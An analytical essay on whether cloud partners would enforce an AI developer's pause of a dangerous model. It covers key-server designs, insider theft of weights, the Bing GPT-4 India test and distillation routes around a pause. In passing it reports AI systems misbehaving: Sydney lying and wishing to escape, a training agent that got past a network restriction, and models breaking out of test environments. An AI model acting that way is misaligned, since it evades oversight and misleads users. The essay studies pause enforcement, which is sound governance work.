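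If the developer keeps the key server on its own machine, the partner cannot get the key by overriding its own software. This is the best arrangement for a pause, but it takes more work. The developer has to build a secure key server that checks the enclaves' documents correctly, and a fault in it could stop a partner from starting new machines even when no pause is in effect.

The key server can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND, an American research organisation, effectively requires this for models that need protection from the most capable attackers. This protects very well against theft but makes a pause harder to enforce, because the developer no longer has a server of its own to turn off. The developer could send the enclave an instruction to stop, but the partner controls the network and could block the message.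 For a pause to work anyway, the enclave's permission to run the model would have to expire unless the developer renewed it.

Even with the right key server, the developer has to trust the hardware. The cloud company guarantees that nobody has stolen the secret the machine uses to sign its documents, but also has physical access to the machines, which makes some attacks easier. Both companies also need to check the agreed program, because a company that built it alone could add a way to leak the weights. The paper's protections cover only models that are answering requests, not fine-tuning or the checkpoints of a halted training run.

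Versions of this technology are already available. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a chip design that lets the company hosting a model run it but not read it. Cohere, another AI developer, offers an encrypted service for its models. Cohere's *Security Model* says the infrastructure operator can still stop or restart the environment. This wouldn't undermine a pause, and a restart might help enforce one, because the enclave would have to request the key again.

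It is unclear whether Anthropic uses confidential inference for Claude on any partner's cloud. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research, not a product. A later LessWrong post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, speculates that Anthropic is building such a system and gives a roughly 70% chance that both Anthropic and OpenAI will launch one by mid-2027. AWS's description of Bedrock's deployment accounts does not mention a developer-controlled key.

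### Whether Anthropic's security promises cover cloud staff

Without encryption of this kind, the weights are only as safe as the cloud company's own security, as Habryka argued in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft. Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, promised to protect certain models against theft by groups including corporate espionage teams. These protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), did not cover theft by "sophisticated insiders", whom the policy defined as insiders with access to systems that process model weights.

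Habryka argued that a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order a team to copy Claude's weights. The team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could alter the access logs or redirect the weights to a machine it controlled. He thought that employees of another company were not "insiders" in any normal sense, so Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He considered a theft unlikely and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile within a year.

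Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the policy's exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that this kind of theft was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that their executives would approve such theft. He thought few people at those companies were authorised to access the weights, and promised to push for clearer wording in the policy's next version.

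Habryka's reading of "insider" is better, since most people would not use the word for staff at a competitor's data centre. Karnofsky is probably right that theft was unlikely, given the criminal penalties and the damage to a cloud business if customers found out. But his reply also means that Anthropic did not promise to protect its weights from the people at its partners who could most easily take them.

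Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company committed to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as requiring protection against insider threats. Neither account settles whether a cloud company's employees count as insiders.

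This dispute matters little for a withdrawn model on Bedrock, where AWS already has a working copy with Anthropic's agreement, so no one would need to steal it. It matters more for the models that Anthropic runs itself on Azure machines, and most of all for a halted model, whose checkpoints could be on Amazon's disks. If Anthropic encrypted them with a key held in Amazon's own key service, Amazon would have both the files and a technical way to decrypt them.

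## What partners did when a developer held back or withdrew a model

In 2022 Microsoft let people in India use an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, apparently before the safety review the two companies had agreed on. This is the closest known case to a partner using a model its developer was holding back. In later cases, the developer only gave advice, a government gave the order, or the partner may have had nothing to switch off.

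### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board for decisions of this kind. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one gets a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which presumably includes its use in a Microsoft product. The review includes a search for abilities that nobody has noticed yet. Microsoft states that GPT-4 went through this process, but people in India were apparently using the model before the review.

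The most detailed account comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained internal documents. According to the summary in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 through Bing in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the safety board.

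Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who joined its AGI readiness team in 2021, gave a similar account under oath at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. She didn't think this model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because she wanted OpenAI to have processes that people reliably followed by the time the technology became more powerful.

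Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, so they expected her evidence to hurt OpenAI. But her remark that the model was not very dangerous did not help Musk, which makes the rest of her account more believable. The jury did not have to decide whether she was right, because it found that Musk had sued too late. Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

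Microsoft's account changed over the years. In February 2023 the company launched a new version of Bing with a chatbot that sometimes called itself Sydney. According to Semafor, Microsoft said that month it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models. Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India had complained about Sydney in November 2022, and Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. The company later denied the claim about GPT-4 and then confirmed it, according to Madhyamam.

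The 2023 explanation could be true but incomplete. Microsoft may have started with earlier models in 2020 and switched to GPT-4 two years later. But anyone who relied on the explanation would have concluded that GPT-4 was not involved. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the Indian tests at first, or what it had learned from them. If a partner ran a paused model today inside a product with its own brand name, outsiders might find it just as hard to tell which model the product used.

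Microsoft clearly had a copy of GPT-4, because it had the model working inside a search engine months before OpenAI released it in March 2023. This is also the best evidence that a partner can receive a model well before its launch.

It is less clear whether Microsoft had permission. It presumably had a licence that covered some use of GPT-4, and the safety board's review was an extra condition the companies had agreed on. Microsoft could have argued that a test in one country was an experiment and not a "first release", an ambiguity similar to that of "ship" and "product" in the 2026 terms. But the argument is weak here, since the people using Bing in India were ordinary members of the public.

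Microsoft also chose to go ahead, though calling this defiance of OpenAI would oversimplify it. The safety board was a joint body, so by skipping it Microsoft bypassed its own reviewers as well as OpenAI's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also apparently knew about the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, lists the Indian test among the things he failed to tell OpenAI's board of directors, a complaint that makes sense only if he knew about it. The directors therefore couldn't have objected at the time, and Altman seems not to have pressed the matter. TechCrunch reports that the episode was one of the red flags that led the directors to fire him in November 2023.

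OpenAI doesn't seem to have been strict about the safety board's reviews either. In the winter of 2022, according to Hagey, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. At the trial, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, the lawyer put this to a paid expert witness as a premise, so it is much weaker evidence than Campbell's testimony.

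A partner is less likely to respect a review that the developer treats as optional. If OpenAI's staff had seen the safety board's approval as mandatory, someone would probably have stopped the Indian test or at least reported it to the directors. The 2022 episode suggests that a pause could fail because the partner ignores it or because the developer's staff who deal with the partner every day fail to enforce it.

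### The warning before Bing's launch

Before the new Bing launched worldwide in February 2023, OpenAI also reportedly warned Microsoft that it was rushing GPT-4 into the search engine. Microsoft launched anyway, though at first only to a limited set of users. The Wall Street Journal reported the warning that June, and Business Today (2023) summarised its report.

The warning was justified. Users soon found that the chatbot insulted them, lied, sulked and claimed to have identified its enemies. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Microsoft then restricted the chatbot's responses, and according to Business Today it needed several months of work before people could have long conversations with it again.

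OpenAI advised Microsoft but didn't withdraw GPT-4, and nobody has reported that it tried to block the launch. Microsoft was entitled to weigh the advice and disagree, and it had commercial reasons to do so. OpenAI had released ChatGPT to enormous success a few months earlier, and a chatbot was Bing's first real chance in years to take users from Google.

Still, OpenAI had more experience with the model than anyone, and its warning did not delay the launch. Public complaints changed Microsoft's behaviour within days or weeks. A partner may react far more quickly to public embarrassment than to a developer's prediction of it. Waiting for complaints would be acceptable if the worst outcome were a rude chatbot, but a pause over, say, help with building weapons has to take effect before anything visible happens.

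According to the same Wall Street Journal story, as relayed by Lokmat Times, a few teams inside Microsoft had access to OpenAI's code and model weights, but most did not. The story relies on unnamed sources and dates from 2023, so it can't establish what Microsoft has today.

Restricting the weights to a few teams makes theft and accidental leaks less likely, and it means a pause would depend on a small number of people at Microsoft. If OpenAI could reach them quickly and they had the authority to shut the model down, it could be off within hours. Like outside customers, most of Microsoft's product teams would then have software that sends requests to a model that is no longer running. But if those few teams were told to keep the model running, the rest of Microsoft could continue using it.

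### Nadella's claim that Microsoft could carry on alone

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Companies that had built products on GPT-4 were worried, and Microsoft's chief executive was asked, in effect, what would happen if OpenAI disappeared. The firing had nothing to do with withdrawing a model, but it raised the same practical problem for Microsoft of whether it could keep using OpenAI's models without OpenAI.

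On the day of the firing, Nadella (2023) wrote in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need" for its plans. A few days later he went much further, telling the journalist Kara Swisher on the podcast On With Kara Swisher (2023), "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." He said he didn't want any customer to worry if OpenAI disappeared the next day, because Microsoft could keep serving the product and continue the research and development by itself, with its own people, computers and data.

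Nadella claimed that Microsoft could keep serving the product and continue the development work without OpenAI. If he was right, Microsoft could keep running a model that OpenAI had withdrawn, and might be able to continue developing one that OpenAI had halted.

The claim about serving the product is easy to believe. Nadella said Microsoft's engineers built the infrastructure and tools around OpenAI's models and did the "kernel optimizations", which means rewriting low-level chip code to run faster. Engineers who do that work don't need the developer's help to keep a model online. His statement also fits the report that some Microsoft teams had the weights.

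The claim about development is more doubtful. Nadella was then offering jobs to Altman and to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow him, so the people Nadella was counting on may have included OpenAI's own staff. He was also talking to nervous customers and investors, and had good reason to sound confident.

His testimony at the 2026 trial puts the claim in a different light. According to GeekWire, he told the court that Microsoft had been "outsourcing" much of the core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams went short. That is why he wanted access to the intellectual property that the partnership produced, and wanted Microsoft to keep building up its own knowledge. In an internal email from April 2022 he worried that Microsoft would become IBM and OpenAI the next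 Microsoft. (IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software in its first PCs, and Microsoft ended up with most of the power and profit.)

These statements are compatible, because a company can depend heavily on a supplier for its next product and still be able to keep selling the current one. Microsoft was probably in that position in 2023. Having a partner in that position makes it hardest for a developer to withdraw a current model and easiest to withhold a new one.

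Nadella also told Swisher that Microsoft would never again get into a situation where OpenAI surprised it like this. He said that Microsoft worked with Altman and the management team and had no relationship with the nonprofit's directors. If those directors had decided that November to withdraw a dangerous model, the instruction would have come without warning from people Nadella mostly didn't know, and Microsoft might well have asked Altman whether they meant it.

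### The dispute over o1

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. According to The Information, Microsoft complained that OpenAI was not giving it the technical documentation on how o1 did this.

By then Microsoft had a broad licence and billions of dollars invested, and it still had to ask. A developer has real power over anything it hasn't handed over yet, particularly knowledge that is mostly in its researchers' heads and notes. A contract may entitle the partner to that knowledge, but the partner can't easily enforce this right if staff answer slowly or leave things out. This is encouraging for a pause that halts a training run, because a partner would most want the methods used in that run.

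The dispute seems to have been about commerce and pride, not safety, and OpenAI was not trying to keep o1 itself from Microsoft. The companies later spelled out Microsoft's rights to confidential methods in their October 2025 terms, perhaps partly because of arguments like this one.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went out of service for about 18 days in 2026 after the US government imposed an export control on it. The government reportedly acted after Amazon took its researchers' test results to the White House.

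In one respect, this was a rehearsal for a pause. It showed that a leading model can disappear from the market for more than two weeks and return without the companies that sell it collapsing or losing their customers for good. A cloud company would now have a hard time persuading customers that a sudden withdrawal is unthinkable.

But the order came from a government, so a partner that kept offering the model would have risked penalties, whatever its contract with Anthropic allowed. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 voluntarily, the partner could have asked for more time, pointed to a notice period or disagreed about the risk without risking those penalties. Compliance with an export control is therefore no evidence that a partner would honour a developer's request.

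In either case, Microsoft's service would be very weak evidence of the company's willingness to shut down a model at Anthropic's request, because Anthropic itself runs Fable in Foundry. A better test would be a service that the partner operates, such as Bedrock, if Anthropic asked for a shutdown that no law required.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI identified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety framework. It then released the model in September 2026, starting with a limited group of organisations. Microsoft took a similar approach in Foundry, as Sweetman and Moneypenny announced.

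Microsoft can restrict a powerful OpenAI model to selected customers, and it did so when OpenAI was also being cautious. It gave up some sales, but not for long, and its competitors had no head start. Amazon put Astra on general sale only five days later. A limit that lasted six months, or one that Microsoft thought unnecessary, would be a harder test of its willingness. It's unclear whether OpenAI required the restriction or Microsoft wanted it for its own reasons, such as a shortage of chips.

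OpenAI's pause later that month required even less of its partners. On 20 September an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) got around a network restriction during a training run and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI then paused training of its latest models until it was confident that it had better safeguards. OpenAI's own wording was broader and covered any use of its most capable models with tools, which, read literally, might have included customers' use of Astra on Azure and Bedrock. The press took it to mean work inside OpenAI, in which case Microsoft and Amazon had nothing to switch off.

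GPT-6.1 Astra is the most relevant of the 2026 cases because OpenAI withheld it after planning to release it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October launch. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

It is not publicly known whether Microsoft had received the model. It quite possibly had, because OpenAI's products are supposed to ship first on Azure, Microsoft had Astra ready for its customers on launch day, and OpenAI cancelled the successor's release only days or weeks before it was due. But OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with models that broke out of their test environments, and may have been slower than usual to share copies outside the company.

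There is no public sign that Microsoft has offered GPT-6.1 Astra to anyone. Microsoft may have a copy and be respecting OpenAI's decision, it may never have had a copy, or a few of its engineers may be testing the model internally. The Indian test is a reason not to dismiss the last possibility, because it came to light through a user's complaint, and a purely internal test would have no outside users to complain.

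Pressure on OpenAI has increased since then. In November 2026 California sued the company over rogue AI behaviour (Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, 2026), seeking a court order to make it test and develop its models safely. The lawsuit makes OpenAI less likely to release the shelved model quietly. It probably also makes Microsoft more careful, because Microsoft would not want to sell a model that its developer considered too unreliable to release and that a state attorney general is asking about.

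### Cursor, a customer without a copy

Withdrawing a model is much simpler when the other company has no copy of it. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, used OpenAI's models without having a copy. SpaceX, which already owned OpenAI's competitor xAI, bought Cursor in 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed doing so on 12 November.

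This was a business decision unrelated to safety, but a pause would work the same way. Like the insurer Finch in the invented example, Cursor sent its users' requests to OpenAI and got answers back. It had no copy of the weights, so it couldn't keep running the model whether or not it agreed with OpenAI's decision. OpenAI gave it eleven weeks' notice, presumably for the sake of Cursor's users or because of a contract, but could technically have given it none.

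Microsoft and Amazon also sell OpenAI's models, so a company that has lost access through OpenAI could try to buy it from them. To keep a specific customer from using a model, OpenAI needs its partners to refuse that customer too, and they might see no reason to do so over a purely commercial dispute.

### Why a partner would usually stop

A partner that ignored a pause would risk its access to later models to keep an old one. AI models lose their commercial value quickly. GPT-4 was the best model available in early 2023, and few companies would pay much for it now. A partner that kept selling a withdrawn model might earn good money for six months, then be left with an outdated product and a supplier that no longer trusted it. When Microsoft was dissatisfied over o1, it complained, as one would expect from a company that needed OpenAI's later models.

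Microsoft also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. It holds a 27% stake in the company, and OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to GeekWire. "We're very interested in each other's success," Nadella said of the two companies in an interview reported by The Decoder. A disaster caused by an OpenAI model would damage Microsoft's investment even if the model ran on another company's servers.

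A partner also has its own reputation to protect. Banks, hospitals and governments buy from Microsoft and Amazon largely because they consider them safe choices, and the cloud businesses at stake are much larger than the income from any one model.

These reasons are strong and would probably be enough if the warning were public, specific and serious. But they also applied in 2022 and 2023, when Microsoft needed OpenAI's future models at least as much as it does now, and they did not stop the Indian test or delay Bing's launch.

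One explanation is that neither warning was public, so Microsoft could go ahead despite OpenAI's objections without public embarrassment. A developer that wants its partners to comply should therefore announce a pause publicly and at once, even if its lawyers would prefer to tell the partners privately.

Microsoft may also have thought the risk was small. Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, agreed that the risk from the model in India was small. A partner that has run a model for months without trouble and believes the developer is overreacting seems much more likely than the kind people tend to worry about, which knows a model is dangerous and sells it anyway. Fear for its reputation does little to restrain a partner that doesn't expect a disaster.

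The people who decide may also have different interests from the company. Microsoft's shareholders would suffer if the company lost OpenAI's trust, but a manager on the Bing team in 2022 stood to gain from seeing early how real users reacted to GPT-4, and was unlikely to lose his job over a skipped review. The argument from incentives holds only if the decision reaches someone responsible for the whole relationship.

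### How much money is at stake

The partner's current revenue creates the opposite incentive, and Microsoft may depend on OpenAI for most of its AI revenue. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, puts the share at roughly 70%. The figure comes from an outside analysis of Microsoft's filings, so it depends on what the analysts counted as AI revenue and how they estimated the numbers Microsoft doesn't publish. It is best read as "probably well over half".

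Even if the figure is right, what it implies for a pause depends on where the money comes from. Microsoft earns money when its customers use GPT models on Azure, and also when OpenAI rents Azure's machines for its own work. Heavy dependence on OpenAI gives Microsoft a reason to do what OpenAI asks if most of the 70% is OpenAI's rent, but a reason to resist if most of it comes from reselling GPT models, at least when the paused model has no good substitute.

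Microsoft received $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in a single quarter, which suggests that payments from OpenAI are a large part of the total. A pause that stopped OpenAI from training for a few weeks would hardly affect those payments, since companies usually commit to cloud capacity years ahead. If the pause lasted a year, OpenAI might have trouble paying, and Microsoft might start to see the paused model as the way to save its investment.

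In a July 2019 email, which GeekWire found in the court documents, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its capped return on the investment. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a capped return of $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion. Nadella pointed out at the trial that the return could just as easily have been zero.

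A partner can also use money to influence the developer before any pause. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, wrote in her 2022 notes that the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, wanted to see that revenue before they would justify the next investment, of up to $10 billion. In January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when ChatGPT would get a paid subscription, and said "sooner is best".

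None of this was improper, since investors routinely ask about revenue. But a developer that needs its partner's next payment may hesitate to withdraw the product that brings in the revenue, or may try a milder measure, such as a new filter. A list of pauses that partners ignored would not include such a decision, because the developer would not have paused the model.

Amazon and Google are less dependent on any one developer, because customers who lose a Claude model can switch to another model sold by the same cloud company. Amazon would therefore lose little by complying with a withdrawal, but it would also have less to fear from angering Anthropic if it refused.

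## Training the partner's own models with the developer's technology

A partner could take a paused model off sale, truthfully tell the developer that no customer can reach it, and still use it to train another model. The new model would carry the partner's brand, and outsiders might be unable to tell where its abilities came from.

### Four ways to build on a paused model

Fine-tuning takes the least work if the partner already has the weights, and the resulting variant keeps most of the original's abilities. *MAI (Microsoft)* (2026), systems-analysis.ru's overview of Microsoft's in-house models, lists one that Microsoft made by further training R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Microsoft didn't need DeepSeek's help because DeepSeek had published R1's weights.

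Distillation requires only the paused model's answers. The partner asks it a very large number of questions and trains a second model to respond in the same way. The second model learns more if the partner can also record the original's step-by-step reasoning, or the probability it gives to each possible next word. Turning off the original does not erase answers the partner has already saved, and a partner with the weights can keep producing new ones. The second model is usually weaker than the original. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a Microsoft AI technical report, argues that distilled abilities are quicker to acquire but hold up less well during long further training.

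A partner could also continue training from a checkpoint. It would need the weights, the training code and preferably the optimiser state, a record of recent adjustments that helps training resume smoothly. It would also have to supply data, engineers and many chips. Microsoft used 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days to pre-train its newest large model, MAI-Base-2, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). A partner that started from a developer's nearly finished checkpoint could skip most of pre-training and go straight to post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

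Finally, the partner could use the developer's methods to train a new model. This is the slowest and most expensive option, but the new model would contain none of the paused model's weights or answers, so an order to delete every copy of the paused model would not affect it.

| Way of building on the model | What the partner must get from the developer | What the partner supplies | Developer's help needed later |
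|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Examples, some chips, code to fine-tune the model | No |
| Distillation | Many answers, or the weights to produce them | Questions, a second model, chips | Only if the developer runs the model and the partner needs more answers |
| Continued training | A checkpoint, ideally with training code and optimiser state | Data, engineers, many chips | No, though it would save time |
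| Applying the methods | Documents, code or know-how | Everything else, including a full training run | No, unless important details are missing |

OpenAI's wind-down of research transfers to Microsoft therefore helps only with methods that it has not yet handed over.

### Microsoft's right to pursue AGI

The terms of October 2025 let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies. The Decoder reports that the earlier agreement had ruled this out until 2030. Two weeks after the change, Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, said the company must "train frontier models of all scales" with its own computers and data, according to *Microsoft gains AGI independence under new deal with OpenAI* (Çelebi, 2025).

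Microsoft still trained some models under the old restriction. In August 2025 it released a test version of MAI-1, which it had trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Dataconomy (2025). The model entered a public ranking for text tasks in 13th place, so OpenAI had little reason to treat it as an attempt at AGI.

Another October term applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before AGI had been declared. The resulting models would be "subject to compute thresholds", in OpenAI's words. Compute is the amount of calculation used in training. The term implies that Microsoft was allowed to train its own models with OpenAI's technology, because limiting the size of models it had no right to build would be pointless.

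### How a compute threshold would work

Developers often estimate training compute as six times the number of weights the model uses for each piece of text, multiplied by the number of pieces of text it trains on. MAI-Thinking-1 uses about 35 billion weights at a time, and Microsoft trained it on about 33.6 trillion pieces of text before the reinforcement learning stage. That gives roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations. If the threshold were 10²⁷ operations, an invented figure, Microsoft could have used about 140 times as much compute and stayed below it.

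The companies have not published the real figure, announcing only that the thresholds were "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. That wording could refer to total computation or to the size of the computer. If the limit is on the computer's size, Microsoft could get around it by running a smaller machine for longer.

It's also unclear what happens at the threshold. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* treats it as a limit Microsoft must stay under. This is the natural reading, but Microsoft could instead be allowed to cross the threshold if it gets OpenAI's consent or pays it more money.

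For a pause, the most important question is whether OpenAI's own compute counts toward the threshold. Fine-tuning and distillation use far less compute than training the original model. If only Microsoft's compute counts, Microsoft could fine-tune even OpenAI's most dangerous model and stay far below the threshold. The limit would then apply mainly to very large new models that use OpenAI's methods and to long training runs that continue from a checkpoint.

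Even then, a compute threshold becomes less restrictive as training becomes more efficient, because a company can build a stronger model with the same compute. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this objection to compute limits in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

The timing of the thresholds is also odd, because they would have stopped applying to Microsoft once AGI was declared, just as the models became most powerful.

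### Whether the threshold survived April 2026

The terms that OpenAI announced in April 2026 mention neither compute thresholds nor Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI. Microsoft has kept training large models since then, so it evidently still considers itself free to do so. It is less clear whether the thresholds still apply.

Like the October guardrails condition, the thresholds may still be in the contract even though the April summary doesn't mention them. But they depended on a declaration of AGI. Willison (2026) quotes a joint statement from February 2026 in which the companies confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for establishing it had not changed. The terms announced two months later no longer referred to AGI.

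If the companies removed the process for declaring AGI but kept the thresholds, the thresholds would last as long as the licence. Microsoft would probably not have accepted that in a deal it made to gain certainty. It seems more likely that the companies deleted the thresholds or gave them a new end date, but this is a guess, because neither company has published the contract. OpenAI should not rely on the thresholds to enforce a pause unless its lawyers can identify a clause that keeps them in force.

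### What Microsoft has built

MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft released in June 2026, is the best-documented test of whether the company uses OpenAI's technology in its own models. Microsoft AI says it trained the model from scratch, without distillation from other companies' models. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* describes it as Microsoft's first reasoning model not distilled or fine-tuned from another developer's model.

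The technical report supports the claim in some detail. Microsoft pre-trained the model on about 8,000 GB200 chips in its own cloud, using text it had processed itself. It used no text generated by language models at this stage and tried to remove AI-written material from the pages it collected. The model then learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and is rewarded for good results. It was not first shown examples of another model's reasoning. Bouchard, in a commentary on the report, cautions that the claim is easy to overstate. In later stages Microsoft distilled from its own earlier checkpoints and used some synthetic training environments.

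Outsiders can't fully check any of this, because Microsoft doesn't disclose all its data sources. But the claim is probably true. Many employees would know if it were false, and a false claim would be risky for a company that sells the model to businesses by promoting its clean data.

If so, Microsoft did not make MAI-Thinking-1 by fine-tuning a GPT model, distilling one or continuing from an OpenAI checkpoint, though it could still have used OpenAI's methods. The report credits published work from Google, DeepSeek, Nvidia and others for much of the design, which shows that a company can design much of such a model from public research. However, Microsoft could hardly cite a confidential OpenAI method in a public paper, so the lack of such citations is weak evidence that it used none.

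Microsoft openly uses one piece of OpenAI's technology in the model, the tokenizer, which is software that cuts text into pieces before a model reads it. Microsoft says this made the model easier to connect to its existing tools. Sharing a tokenizer would also make it easier to distil from a GPT model's word probabilities, but that is no reason to think Microsoft did so. OpenAI publishes the tokenizer for anyone to use, and a pause would not change that.

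Microsoft announced in October 2026 that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 80 billion of them at a time. On the same day, Suleyman told employees that Microsoft now had a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the compute, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. A base model is what pre-training produces, before post-training makes it useful to customers.

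Suleyman said that Microsoft had made the comparison "privately and confidentially", and Mint reported that the comparison relied on technical information Microsoft had about OpenAI's models. The tests measured how well each model predicts text. Such a test normally requires the probabilities that a model assigns to every word, and a chatbot's ordinary customers generally can't get these for its base model. If the report is accurate, Microsoft probably had either the base model or OpenAI's measurements of it. Microsoft also apparently knew, or thought it knew, how much compute OpenAI had used.

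This is evidence that Microsoft uses its access to OpenAI to judge its own models, but not that it builds them with OpenAI's technology. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because knowing exactly how good a competitor's model is, and what it cost to train, helps a company decide which of its own experiments to expand. If Microsoft does have OpenAI's base models, it also has good starting points for continued training, whether or not it has ever used them that way.

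The October terms and Microsoft's remark to investors about "innovating on OpenAI IP" make it fairly clear that Microsoft is allowed to adapt OpenAI's technology and does so in some products. There is no comparable public evidence that Microsoft has trained a MAI model on OpenAI's weights, answers or confidential methods.

Microsoft intends to license MAI-Base-2's weights to trusted partners through Foundry, according to Exame. If Microsoft also licensed the weights of a model built on a paused OpenAI model, OpenAI would have to pursue copies held by companies it had no contract with.

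### Building on Claude

Anthropic's standard commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to train competing models without its approval. A customer that distils Claude into a competing model without approval therefore breaches the terms even before a pause, and Anthropic needs no new clause to object. OpenAI has a similar rule for ordinary customers, but Microsoft's separate licence apparently allows more.

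Amazon and Google also have their own contracts with Anthropic, so the standard terms may not fully apply to them. Amazon's developers are allowed to build with Claude, and Amazon could argue that this includes using Claude's answers to train Nova, its own family of models. Anthropic would reply that building a product on a service is different from copying the service's abilities, and Anthropic's reading seems the better one. Google has not announced any right to use Claude to train its own Gemini models. Amazon's customers can fine-tune Claude only inside Bedrock, so they don't get weights they could take elsewhere.

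Distillation usually takes a very large number of requests, so Anthropic could notice an unusual pattern on a service it runs itself, but it would have trouble catching a breach on Bedrock, where it can't see requests. If a team at Amazon used Claude there to train a Nova model, Anthropic might find out only from an employee, a lawsuit or a suspicious similarity between the two models.

### Competing without the paused model

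A partner that builds a model independently is not continuing the developer's model. A licence cannot stop a partner from doing this, because it covers only the developer's own technology, but a separate promise not to compete could. OpenAI had something close to such a promise in the old restriction on Microsoft's pursuit of AGI, which it gave up in October 2025.

Microsoft intends to use this freedom. Ali Farhadi, who leads its Superintelligence team, called self-sufficiency a long-term mission in an interview with Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*. The company already uses MAI models in Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot, and it released seven more on 17 November 2026. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that one of them, a cybersecurity model, beats GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. Microsoft's own comparison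 on a single test doesn't establish that the model can do everything that worried OpenAI about Astra.

Whether such a model defeats the purpose of a pause depends on why the developer paused. If OpenAI withdrew a model because of a fault specific to that model, such as a tendency to deceive users, Microsoft's independent model would probably not have the same fault, and customers who switched to it would be safer. If OpenAI stopped because it thought any model that good at hacking was too dangerous to sell, a Microsoft model with the same skill would pose the same danger. OpenAI could object, but it would have no more right to block Microsoft's model than to block one of Google's.

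Nadella told investors in July that every model is replaceable, according to Exame. Good in-house models would put Microsoft in a position like Amazon's, with less to lose whether it complied with a pause or refused.

To restrain independently built models, a developer would need limits that its competitors also accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026 that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would account for more efficient pre-training, but thezvi points out that it would miss improvements from post-training. Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date, and Microsoft's AI chief objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's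 *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The objection is reasonable when each company tests on its own data, although Microsoft had told its staff a month earlier that it had beaten OpenAI in a comparison of this kind.

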